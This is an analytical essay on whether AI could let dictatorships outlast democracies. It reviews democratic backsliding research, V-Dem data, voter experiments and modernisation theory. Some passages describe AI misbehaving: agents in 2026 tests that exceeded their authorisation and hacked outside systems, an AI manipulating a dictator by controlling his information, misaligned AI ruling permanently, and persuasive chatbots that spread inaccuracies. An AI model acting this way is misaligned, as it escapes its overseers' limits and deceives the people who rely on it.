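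Some trade-off will remain, but its size depends on the system's accuracy. If accuracy rose to 99.99%, the same system would wrongly flag only about 100 people, so half of those it flagged would be real threats. A second, independent check could also clear most of the innocent people. Some rulers also care little about such mistakes. Stalin's police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938, most of them innocent, and he ruled until he died in 1953.

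### Whether the machines would obey

The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. That control made Sejanus the most powerful man in Rome. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari suggests that an AI system could gain power in the same way over a dictator who trusts it to identify his enemies. He thinks this would be easier than gaining power over a democracy, because the AI would have to manipulate only one suspicious man.

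He imagines a system waking a dictator at night to warn him that his defence minister will kill him in the morning. If the dictator believes every such warning, the system effectively chooses his ministers, but if he ignores them, he may die. He could check the warning with a second system, but he would need to know that the two were independent and that neither would mislead him. A president who received the same warning would have courts and a legislature to investigate it, and his government would survive even if he made the wrong choice.

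Harari also thinks dictatorships are unusually hard to explain to a machine, because their written rules differ from their real ones. The Russian constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but Russian officials know not to take this literally. An AI system would have to learn which promises to ignore without learning to ignore the ruler's own orders. Democracies have some of this trouble too, but a government that lies more gives its AI systems more contradictions to learn.

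Some evidence suggests that this kind of obedience is difficult to produce. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), who studied censorship in Chinese chatbots, say that alignment techniques alone are too unreliable to satisfy China's strict rules. A chatbot that says something forbidden only causes embarrassment, and a company can filter its answers. A robot army would need to be far more reliable, and there might be no time for anyone to check what it did.

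Developers outside China have had worse problems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were testing had exceeded their authorisation and broken into outside organisations' computer systems. The incidents show that some of the world's most experienced developers could not reliably keep their agents within set limits, although they do not show that the agents would have betrayed a ruler, because these were tests of hacking ability. A company can respond by pausing its work, but a dictator whose police and army ran on such systems could not safely switch them off.

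In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states, he says, control people mainly through punishment and loyalty. They cannot imprison an AI agent or frighten it into confessing, and its loyalty to the nation or the party would only be simulated. Autonomous agents could also copy themselves or move across borders faster than any police force could follow.

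Veitch's argument is about how law and political authority work, and he does not test it. Its main weakness is that a ruler does not need to punish a machine if he can retrain it, and does not need its loyalty to be sincere if it always acts loyal. Human loyalty is often feigned too, as Ceaușescu discovered. So his argument depends almost entirely on whether developers can solve the alignment problem.

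*AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons to think that AI systems might eventually be more dependable than people. People who serve a dictator always have other desires, such as survival and status, whereas developers might design an AI system to care about one goal much more single-mindedly. They could also test it in thousands of simulated crises. A dictator could repeatedly give copies of an AI general a convincing chance to overthrow him and see what they do, which he cannot do with a human general.

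If a dictatorship never solves the alignment problem but keeps building more capable systems, Finnveden and his co-authors think misaligned AI could end up ruling permanently. This matters to anyone who takes comfort in the chance that AI would disobey a dictator, because his subjects would not regain power when he lost it.

In a possible middle case, AI is reliable enough for clerical work and surveillance, but rulers see that it is too unreliable to command an army. A cautious dictator would then keep human officers, and with them the risk of a coup. This would preserve some chance of a return to democracy, but only while rulers recognised the danger of automating military command and resisted the temptation to do so.

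### Which weaknesses would remain

Some of a dictatorship's weaknesses are shortages of labour or attention, and better AI would probably remove most of these. Censorship and surveillance are expensive. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. If machines did the work of most human censors and analysts, an economic slowdown would threaten this spending less. AI could also remove the problem of keeping soldiers and police loyal, but only if alignment works.

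| Weakness | What better AI could change | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of watching everyone | Machines replace most human staff | Little |
| Officials who hide bad news | Sensors report directly to the capital | Tampering by whoever runs the sensors |
| Citizens who hide their opinions | Behaviour reveals many of them | Thresholds that people do not know themselves |
| Soldiers and police who may desert | Aligned machines replace them | The risk that one flaw makes all the machines fail together |
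| A ruler's bad decisions | He gets better advice | His freedom to ignore it |

Bad decisions are the weakness AI seems least likely to cure. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how a dictator becomes trapped in them. Repression protects him for now but gives him more to fear if he loses power, so he chooses advisers more for loyalty than for competence. Their poor advice makes serious mistakes more likely. An aligned AI adviser could be both loyal and competent, which would break this cycle. But the engineers who built it would have good reason to make it more agreeable, because they would otherwise be giving a dangerous man a machine that told him he was wrong.

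Even with honest advice, the dictator could do what he liked. An AI system with the power to overrule him could prevent this, but then he would no longer be the dictator. In a democracy, a leader who ignores good advice can lose the next election.

A regime can survive a weakness of this kind. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions, and the Communist Party still governs China. So a dictator's poor judgement may be much more dangerous to his subjects than to his rule. Over a thousand years, though, even a 0.2% annual risk of a fatal blunder would probably end such a regime.

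## The view that democracies are fragile

Even with such weaknesses, dictatorships could outlast democracies if democracies break down easily. Political scientists who feared for democracy once worried mainly about coups and revolutions, but they now worry more about elected leaders who weaken whatever could remove them from office.

Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, looked at 197 occasions between 1973 and 2018 when Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. Elected leaders who undermined democracy accounted for 88 of them and military coups for 46. Most of the others involved instability, civil conflict or unelected rulers. Since the 2000s, by Svolik's count, elected leaders have been responsible for about four in five democratic breakdowns. His definition of breakdown is loose, because a country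 can fall from Free to Partly Free and still hold fair elections. Elected leaders' share could also have risen partly because there were fewer coups.

### How leaders dismantle democracy legally

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo observed that open coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer, while what she called executive aggrandisement had become more common. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, usually through a parliament or a referendum. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt describe how such leaders win over courts, prosecutors and tax authorities, sideline opposition politicians, newspapers and the business people who fund them, and then rewrite the rules.

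Hungary is the standard example. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won about 53% of the vote and two thirds of the seats in parliament, which was enough to change the constitution. His government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. It also enlarged the constitutional court, put allies in charge of regulating the media and redrew the electoral map. In 2014 the party won two thirds of the seats again, with about 45% of the vote.

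Each of these steps was hard to resist. Parliament had voted for them, so opponents could not simply call them illegal, and the courts that might have objected were changing too. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls the result a "Frankenstate", because a government can assemble it from rules that each exist in some respectable democracy. Remedies came too late. The European Union's highest court ruled against the new retirement age in 2012, but many of the judges never returned to their old posts.

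Levitsky and Ziblatt think written rules protect democracy only if politicians refrain from using their legal powers to the full. For example, a majority that can legally add judges to a court could keep adding them until it won every case. If the opposition does the same when it takes power, it weakens the restraint it is trying to defend, but if it doesn't, the first party keeps its advantage.

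Election winners are tempted to use their office to make their next defeat less likely. Roberts, Bunce and colleagues call this the winner's dilemma in *Global Challenges to Democracy*. Theorists of democracy had worried more about losers, who might prefer a coup to another defeat.

### Why citizens fail to act together

No higher authority can punish a government for breaking the constitution, so its citizens have to. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. Officials will respect limits on their power only if they expect enough citizens to turn against them if they don't.

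Suppose a country has two groups, A and B, and each values its rights at 8 a year. The ruler tries to take 3 from group A. A group that protests loses 1, and the ruler backs down only if both groups protest. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B protests | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A protests** | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 4, B has 8 |
| **A stays quiet** | A has 5, B has 7 | A has 5, B has 8 |

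Group B does better this year by staying quiet, whatever Group A does. A expects this and stays quiet too, because protesting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5. The ruler succeeds even though the two groups could have stopped him by protesting together.

B might still protest if it thought about later years. If the ruler is equally likely to pick either group as his next victim, B can expect to lose 1.5 a year once the groups have stopped defending each other, so giving up 1 now to keep the alliance is worthwhile. It is no longer worthwhile if B is confident that the ruler will only attack A, or if he gives B a share of what he takes. If that share is 1, B has 9 by staying quiet.

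Both groups also have to agree on what counts as an attack. Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that people can punish violations together only if they share a standard for judging them. A constitution can supply that standard when the violation is obvious, as it was to South Koreans who saw soldiers at their parliament in December 2024. A new retirement age for judges is much less obviously an attack, and a careful leader can keep taking steps like this until the people who would have organised a protest have lost their newspapers or their jobs.

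### Why voters keep a leader who breaks the rules

In a democracy, citizens can punish a leader by voting for somebody else, which is much easier than protesting. Hungarians, Turks and Venezuelans all had several chances to vote against their leaders while those leaders were weakening democracy.

Svolik argues that voters didn't stop leaders who undermined democracy because they cared about other things as well as democracy, and a polarising leader made them choose. He rejects the explanation that voters could not tell what was happening, since the press and the opposition in Hungary and Turkey complained loudly for years. He also rejects the explanation that voters did not care about democracy. In Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, between 70% and 90% of people agreed with statements such as that democracy has problems but is the best system.

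Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, set this out as a formula. A voter whose ideal policy is *x* gets the following payoff from a candidate with policy *p*:

−*α*(*x* − *p*)² − *δM*

Here *α* is how much the voter cares about policy, *M* is how undemocratic the candidate is, and *δ* is how much the voter cares about that. A voter who prefers a rule-breaking leader's policies will abandon him only if the policy loss from switching is less than *δM*.

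In a hypothetical electorate, voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, with *α* = 1 and *δ* = 6. The leader starts with 60% of the vote. He then breaks a democratic rule, which raises his *M* from 0 to 1, while the challenger's stays at 0.

| | Challenger's policy | Leader's policy | Cost of switching for a voter at 5 | What that voter does | Leader's vote after breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
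| Parties close together | 3 | 5 | 4 | Switches | 45% |
| Parties far apart | 1 | 7 | 12 | Stays | 55% |

The voter at 5 cares equally about democracy in both rows. When the parties are close, he loses 4 in policy by voting for the challenger, which is less than the value of 6 he places on the rule. When they are far apart, he would lose 12, so he tolerates the violation and the leader wins.

Small steps help the leader even when the parties are close. A violation a third as serious has a weight of only 2 for each voter, and the leader would still win with 55%. If he commits one such violation in each of three terms and voters judge each one separately, he wins every time, whereas committing all three at once would have cut his vote to 45% and defeated him. Voters who kept a running total would vote him out by the third violation.

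### What American voters did in an experiment

Most surveys ask people directly whether they support democracy, and people can say yes without giving anything up. In an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), Svolik said "we are badly mismeasuring" how much people care about democracy. He and Graham therefore tested what people would give up for it.

In August and September 2018, Graham and Svolik asked 1,691 American voters to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. Each voter made 16 choices. The candidates' party, age, profession and policies varied at random, and in some pairs one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Graham and Svolik described these positions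 in neutral language, but they had checked one to three weeks earlier that most respondents recognised such practices as undemocratic.

Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's average share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. A drop that large would lose most elections, but many of the pairs of candidates were unrealistic because their parties and policies were assigned at random. In pairs that resembled real American elections, the undemocratic candidate lost only 3.5 percentage points.

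Party loyalty explains much of the difference. When neither candidate held an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate over the other party's. When their own candidate held one, 54.8% still chose him, so only about 13% of his supporters defected. Republicans and Democrats were about equally forgiving of their own side, and both were harsher on the other. Primaries would not solve this, although a voter could use them to punish a candidate without helping the other party. The voters who would punish him most belong to the other party, and most states don't let them vote in his primary.

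In a two-candidate race, a loss of only 3.5 points would defeat anyone who would otherwise have won with less than 53.5%. Voters can therefore deter rule-breaking in competitive districts, but hardly at all in safe ones.

The respondents' choices carried no risk for them, so the experiment might overstate their principles. It might also understate them, since a real scandal can dominate the news for weeks. A 2017 incident in Montana gives some idea of how real voters behave. The evening before a special election for Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted the next day. Only politically moderate precincts punished him, and he won by six points. An assault is a poor proxy for an attack on democratic rules, but the pattern matches their model's prediction.

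Voters in more troubled democracies behaved similarly. In 2016 Svolik offered Venezuelans a choice between a left-wing candidate who would keep the biased electoral commission and a right-wing one who would make it independent. A narrow majority chose the right-wing candidate, but most left-wing voters preferred the left-wing one.

### Presidents and inequality

Some constitutions may cope with polarisation better than others. Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that presidential systems are especially fragile. A president and a legislature can each claim that the people elected them, and nothing settles which of them should win a dispute. A parliament can dismiss a failing prime minister within days, but a president usually stays until the term ends, however bad the crisis. The president also doesn't have to share the office, so the stakes of the election are very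 high.

*What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by Adam Przeworski and colleagues, found that presidential democracies between 1950 and 1990 had an expected life of about 20 years, and parliamentary ones about 70. Those lifespans correspond to breakdown rates of about 5% and 1.4% a year, which seems to support Linz. But José Antonio Cheibub argued in a 2007 book that presidentialism did not cause the difference. Many presidential democracies, particularly in Latin America, had replaced military dictatorships, and armies that have ruled before are more likely to seize power again. Once Cheibub allowed for this, the form of government had little effect on whether democracies survived.

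Linz's argument also fits coups better than takeovers by elected leaders. Orbán and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan were both prime ministers while they consolidated power in Hungary and Turkey. A prime minister with a large, disciplined majority has no separately elected branch to obstruct him. Erdoğan already dominated Turkey by the time he moved it to a presidential system.

Linz thought the United States had escaped the dangers of presidentialism because its parties were moderate and loosely organised. Roberts and colleagues point out that the parties have since polarised. They also cite Linz's earlier warning that a two-party system would end in self-destruction or civil war if the parties' ideologies were extremely far apart. This prediction is too strong to take literally, but it suggests that separating the branches of government does little to protect democracy when one polarised party controls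 them all.

Economic inequality could make democracy fragile by giving each side more to lose. Carles Boix (2003) and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) argued that the rich accept democracy more readily when it will not cost them much. Suppose the average income in a country is 100, and the government taxes all incomes at 20% and shares the money equally, so everyone gets back 20. If the richest people earn 200, they pay 40 and lose 20 overall. In a less equal country where they earn 1,000, they pay 200 and lose 180, so they have much more reason to finance a coup.

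Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman tested the theory that conflict between rich and poor brings down democracies in *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) by examining how individual regimes changed between 1980 and 2000. Such conflict drove less than a third of the reversions from democracy to autocracy, which is a serious problem for the theory.

Inequality may matter in a different way, however. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), found that income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion, even in rich countries. A plausible reason is that people who think the system has cheated them are more willing to let a leader attack its institutions. The evidence is correlational, and there are many exceptions. Hungary was fairly equal by international standards when Orbán took power, while South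 Africa is among the world's most unequal countries and remains a democracy. If Rau and Stokes are right, an AI boom that mainly enriched the owners of capital would endanger democracy long before it made workers unnecessary.

### How far democracy had declined by 2025

V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though Nord and colleagues say the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Their best estimate has fallen from a peak of 95 in 2016, a net loss of about 1% of democracies a year.

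Liberal democracies have declined faster, from 45 in 2009 to 31. Forty-four countries, with 41% of the world's people, were becoming more autocratic, while only 18 were becoming more democratic. Some of the 44 were already autocracies. Governments in 32 of the 44 had increased media censorship, and those in 30 had increased repression of civil society. Ten countries were new to the list, including Italy and the United Kingdom.

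The decline is larger when countries are weighted by population. The average country was about as democratic as in 1995, but the average person lived under a level of democracy last seen in 1978. India, which V-Dem now classes as an electoral autocracy, accounts for much of the gap because of its large population.

V-Dem is harshest on the United States, which it no longer considers a liberal democracy. The country's score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. Nord and colleagues say that Orbán needed about four years to do comparable damage, and Erdoğan about a decade. The score for how well the legislature constrains the executive fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nord and colleagues describe this as losing a third, though it is closer to 29%. As evidence, they say that Congress let President Donald Trump cancel spending it had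 approved and rarely investigated his administration. Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. The score for the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

The American scores for elections did not fall in 2025, but this offers little reassurance because V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when a country holds them. The 2025 scores still describe the 2024 election, which V-Dem judged free and fair. The scores cannot change until the midterms of November 2026.

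### Whether the experts have become harsher

Most of these scores depend on expert judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that this could make democracy appear to be declining, because experts who read constantly about its death might give a lower score to behaviour they would have excused twenty years earlier. Little and Meng therefore looked at measures that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

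Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that objective indicators capture only part of democracy, that choosing them also takes judgement, and that there was little evidence of growing bias among the experts. The first point matters because a leader who follows Orbán's methods can leave almost no trace in the objective indicators. He holds elections on time and breaks no term limit, since a prime minister usually has none.

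V-Dem's own results also make it unlikely that ratings fell only because its experts became gloomier in general. Gloomier experts should have marked everything down, but over the past decade freedom of expression declined substantially in 44 countries and freedom of association in only 24, and some countries, including Poland and Brazil, have recently improved. The experts could still have become harsher mainly about countries that newspapers describe as backsliding, which would be hard to detect.

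V-Dem also re-estimates its whole dataset every year, which can change its counts for past years. Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier V-Dem count in which the number of democracies peaked at 100 in 2011, but in the latest edition it peaked at 95 in 2016. The difference of five between these peaks is more than half the decline of eight since 2016, so the exact number of democracies lost is not very reliable.

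Both sides could be largely right. Courts and newspapers may have become weaker in many countries while voters in most of them can still remove their governments. Democratic erosion would then be widespread, but the breakdown rate would have risen much less. Whether the breakdown rate rises later depends on how often leaders who have weakened courts and newspapers win elections they would otherwise have lost.

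### What AI adds

AI could help such a leader by persuading voters. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the American election of 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect that earlier studies had found for television-style adverts. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

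The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of which were inaccurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a much larger study of 19 language models and almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

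Changing an opinion in a trial is much easier than changing the result of an election. Trial participants agreed to talk to a chatbot and mostly heard only one side. In a campaign, people have to choose to have the conversation, remember it when they vote, and stay persuaded despite what the other side tells them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that ordinary campaign contact had, on average, almost no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections.

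Suppose one voter in twenty has a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and 4% of them change sides as a result. This would move 0.2% of the electorate and change the margin by 0.4 percentage points. Elections are occasionally that close, but if the other party has a chatbot too, much of the effect will cancel out.

The cost of reaching voters matters as much as the strength of the argument. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, but said that traditional campaigns were still much easier to expand. A company whose assistant people already use every day would not have trouble expanding its reach. If a government controlled or could intimidate that company, the government's chatbot could reach most voters while the opposition's could not. The effects of the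 two sides' persuasion would then no longer cancel out, as happens when a leader controls the television stations. No experiment has yet tested this.

Persuasion might also be weakest where Svolik thinks democracy is most at risk. The chatbots moved voters much less in the United States than in Canada or Poland, perhaps because Americans already had firm opinions about Trump. This would make it harder for a leader to win over his opponents with AI, but also harder for anyone to persuade his supporters to abandon him.

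AI could help an elected leader more by doing the work of officials who might resist him. Purging a civil service normally makes a government less competent, and voters notice when pensions arrive late. According to estimates cited by Nord and colleagues, more than 300,000 employees left the American federal government in 2025. If AI systems could do civil servants' jobs, a leader could dismiss those who objected to his orders without making the government less competent.

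Even the suspicion of manipulation can disrupt an election. In 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the results of a presidential election after accusations of Russian interference, although nobody had established how many votes the interference had changed. The country had to vote again in 2025. As AI makes interference campaigns cheaper, losing candidates will find it easier to blame their defeat on one, and a leader who wants to cancel an election will have a more believable excuse.

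## The view that established democracies are hard to destroy

Political scientists who expect democracy to last mostly accept that elected leaders have weakened it in many countries. But they argue that nearly all the democracies that ended were poor, young or both.

### How the breakdown rate falls with income

In *Modernization* (1997), Przeworski and Limongi followed 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that earned at least half their income from oil. They classed every regime as a democracy or an autocracy, sorted each country's years by income per head, and counted how many regimes of each type ended. The last column below applies the two-rate formula, *D* = *a* / (*a* + *d*), to their figures.

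| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Democracies that broke down each year (*d*) | Autocracies that democratised each year (*a*) | Long-run share of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 30% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 42% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 3.3% | 1.6% | 33% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 72% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 0.9% | 6.4% | 88% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 88% |
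| Over 7,000 | 0% | 3.3% | 100% |

At the rate in the top row, a democracy lasts eight years on average. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, whose income in 1975 was $6,055. Above that level, 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years without a breakdown, including 252 years of economic crisis. In countries with incomes below $2,000, about one in nine years of falling income led to a breakdown the next year.

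Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracies above Argentina's income level could expect to last forever, but 736 years of data can't establish that. If the true breakdown rate were 0.4% a year, the chance of seeing no breakdowns in that time would still be about 5%, and a democracy would have about a one in fifty chance of lasting a thousand years. They also set the threshold at the income of the richest democracy they had seen break down, which makes the absence of breakdowns above it less surprising.

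### Whether wealth creates democracy or only protects it

Two things could explain why most rich countries are democracies. Economic growth might bring autocracies down, as Deudney and Ikenberry expected it to in China. Or autocracies might fall for reasons unrelated to growth, such as a lost war or the death of a founder, and the democracies that replace them might survive only in rich countries. The share of rich countries that are democratic would then gradually rise, because democracies in rich countries hardly ever fall.

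Przeworski and Limongi favour the second explanation. Autocracies in their data became less stable as incomes rose to about $6,000, but more stable after that. Singapore was still an autocracy in 1990 with an income of $11,698. Where countries grew rich and then democratised, the sequence may have been a coincidence. Taiwan, for example, had an income of $968 in 1961 and was holding contested presidential elections by the mid-1990s. But if its autocracy had faced a 2% risk of falling each year for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had about an even chance of falling by 1995.

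Boix and Stokes challenged this conclusion by arguing in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003) that growth also makes autocracies more likely to democratise. But the protective effect on existing democracies matters more for the long-run share of democracies. Above $5,000, about 5.7% of autocracies and 0.23% of democracies ended each year. At those rates, 96% of such countries would eventually be democracies. Doubling the rate at which autocracies ended would raise the share only to 98%.

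A more serious criticism is that wealth may not cause either effect. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* compares countries with their own past instead of with one another, and finds that the link between income and democracy disappears. Something earlier in a country's history, such as the institutions its colonisers set up, might have made the country both rich and stable. Other researchers have tried to isolate changes in income unrelated to politics, and they do find an effect, so the dispute is unresolved. Which side is right makes little difference to a forecast for Denmark while the old conditions hold. It would matter a lot if AI made countries rich in a new way, because the new wealth might arrive without whatever had protected democracy.

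Latin America fits the income rule badly. *Level of Development and Democracy* found that income had only a modest effect on democracy there between 1945 and 1996. Much of the poor fit comes from Argentina, where democracy fell repeatedly at income levels at which few other democracies fell.

### Why old democracies rarely fall

Older democracies are also more likely to survive. Treisman's draft paper *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) found that, leaving aside foreign occupations, no democracy had failed after more than 52 years. Venezuela's failed after 51 years, by one index. According to the Polity database of regime scores, 73% of breakdowns happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000.

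Old democracies could be safer because their institutions grow stronger with time, or because the weak democracies have already fallen. Suppose half of a group of new democracies each have a 5% chance of breaking down each year, and the other half a 0.5% chance. The average rate is 2.75% at first. After fifty years most of the weak ones have fallen, and the average among the survivors is about 0.9%, although no country has become safer.

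Old democracies are likely to survive, either because institutions strengthen with time or because only democracies that were strong from the start last long enough to become old. In the first case, South Korea's democracy should become safer as it ages. In the second, it won't, and a democracy whose strength came from particular economic conditions could lose that strength when those conditions change.

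### The record since 2000

The democracies created between about 1975 and 2000, which political scientists call the third wave, began in unusually good conditions. The Soviet Union was declining or gone, and the United States and Western Europe dominated the world and promoted democracy. Then China rose, Russia became more aggressive, and the 2008 financial crisis discredited many Western governments. Levitsky and Way point out in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* (2023) that the vast majority of third-wave democracies survived anyway.

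*The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* (2024) gives two reasons why third-wave democracies have lasted. The first is that many of them grew rich. Excluding oil states, the number of high-income countries rose from 25 in 1987 to 53, and in 2022 Freedom House rated all but Hungary and Singapore as Free. The second is that would-be autocrats were often weak, which helped democracy survive in many of the roughly twenty poorer countries that have it. President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine fell in 2014 when his security forces abandoned him. His successor, Petro Poroshenko, sought martial law in 2018, apparently to delay an election, but his own allies resisted and he lost the election heavily.

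AI may threaten the second kind of resilience most directly. If a weak government could buy software and machines to do the work of competent administrators and obedient police, it would no longer have the weaknesses that saved democracy in Ukraine.

Treisman tested whether democracies have recently failed more often than their circumstances would suggest. He fitted a model to data up to 1999, using only income and the state's administrative capacity, and used it to predict the number of breakdowns from 2000 to 2018. The model predicted 22 by Polity's definition, 24 by Freedom House's and 30 by that of the Lexical Index, another database. The actual numbers were 22, 22 and 31. So by all three measures, democracies failed about as often as one would expect when many poor countries have recently become democracies.

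By V-Dem's measure, however, the model predicted 19 breakdowns and there were 40. Either V-Dem detects erosion that other measures miss, or its experts have become harsher in their ratings. Treisman could raise the prediction to 46 by adding economic growth and signs of earlier fragility, but a model this sensitive to a few added variables offers limited reassurance.

In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) used a longer record, from 1920 to 2019, to estimate how likely an electoral democracy is to survive for twenty years. The last column converts their estimates into a constant annual rate.

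| Income per head | Chance of surviving 20 years | Implied breakdown rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | slightly over one in three | about 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

They also found that democracies have been slightly safer since 2000. The annual risk of a coup fell by 0.9 percentage points, while the risk of a takeover by an elected leader rose by 0.6. Even so, by the optimists' own figures, a democracy in the bottom row has only about a one in five chance of lasting a thousand years.

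Brownlee and Miao found that erosion was a poor guide to breakdown. They counted 30 democracies whose V-Dem score dropped substantially between 2000 and 2019, and only eight of them (27%) broke down. That is not much more than the rate among democracies without such a drop, which was roughly 21%. In Ecuador, for example, President Rafael Correa looked likely in 2013 to rule for life. By 2017 he had given up on re-election and backed an ally, Lenín Moreno, who won and then undid much of what Correa had built.

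Brownlee and Miao acknowledge an earlier study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, which found that more than two thirds of democracies that eroded eventually broke down. The two studies used different definitions, but the length of the record probably matters too. A country that began to erode in 2015 had only four years to break down before Brownlee and Miao's data ended, so some of their 22 survivors may break down later.

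### Why money might protect elections

Przeworski and Limongi suggest that a dictatorship is less worth fighting for in a rich country. Doubling a person's income matters much more if he lives on $500 a year than if he lives on $50,000, but he could die in a civil war at either income. A rich country also has more to lose in a war and takes longer to rebuild.

That argument fits coups and civil wars better than gradual takeovers without a fight. For gradual takeovers, Levitsky and Way emphasise that capitalist development spreads money and organisation among many people outside the government. Suppose an opposition party needs $100 million. If ten donors give $10 million each, the government can halve the party's budget by frightening five of them. It would have to frighten half a million people if the money came from a million donors giving $100 each.

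Cities and schools may also help democracies survive. Educated people who live close together and have professional skills can more easily follow what a government is doing and organise against it. Przeworski and Limongi found that schooling made democracies more likely to survive at any given income, but that income had a much stronger independent effect.

Brownlee and Miao add that holding elections makes it somewhat harder to abolish them, even in poor countries. A leader who won power by competing for votes has rivals with parties and supporters of their own. To rule indefinitely, he has to defeat all of them, along with those of his own supporters who didn't vote for a dictatorship, and do so without an army that is willing to shoot. They report that of 35 regimes that held real but unfair elections, more than half later became democracies and fewer than a fifth came under one-man rule.

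Private wealth protects an opposition only if the wealthy can risk angering the government. Hungary's most-read news website, Origo, belonged to a large telecoms company. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, 2026) describes how Orbán's government used licences and state contracts to persuade the company to dismiss Origo's editor and later sell the site. The buyer had ties to Orbán and money from friendly banks. Origo then stopped criticising the government.

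Something similar has happened in the United States, which has far more private wealth. Levitsky and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* count of lawsuits against President Trump's executive orders. Large, top-tier law firms represented about 75% of the plaintiffs in his first term but only 15% in 2025, after his administration had threatened several such firms. Reid Hoffman, one of the Democrats' largest donors, cut back his contributions and said he feared retribution. The richest firms and donors were easy to find and had a lot to lose, so their money protected the opposition less than the amount would suggest.

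### Hungary, Turkey and the United States

Whether rich democracies have started to fall depends on where one sets the cutoff between democracy and autocracy. Treisman lists the richest democracy to break down under each of the main democracy indices, using data up to about 2020.

| Index and standard | Richest breakdown | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House: no longer "Free" | Hungary, 2018 | $26,000 |
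| V-Dem: no longer an electoral democracy | Hungary, 2018 | $26,000 |
| V-Dem: no longer a liberal democracy | Poland, 2016 | $25,000 |
| Polity: score below 6 | Malaysia, 2014 | $22,000 |
| Lexical Index: elections no longer competitive | Turkey, 2018 | $19,000 |

Turkey is the strongest counterexample to the old claim that no democracy breaks down above Argentina's 1975 income. Brownlee and Miao accept that Turkey's democracy broke down, at an income about 70% higher than Argentina's. But the weaker claim, that such breakdowns are rare, still holds. At a rate of 0.15% a year, one would expect one or two breakdowns among fifty rich democracies over twenty years, which roughly matches the two cases of Turkey and Hungary.

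Hungary is harder to classify. Brownlee and Miao counted it as a democracy that had eroded and survived. Yascha Mounk objected in *The Danger Is Real* (2022) that they had declared both Hungary and the United States survivors too early. Under Przeworski and Limongi's rule for such cases, a regime whose ruling party has won more than two terms and never lost counts as an autocracy until the party loses an election and gives up power, at which point the whole period is reclassified as democratic. By that rule, Hungary's status for every year since 2010 depended on the election of April 2026. The rule avoids guesswork about motives, but it can classify a country only after the event, so it can't help people judge whether a democracy is in danger now.

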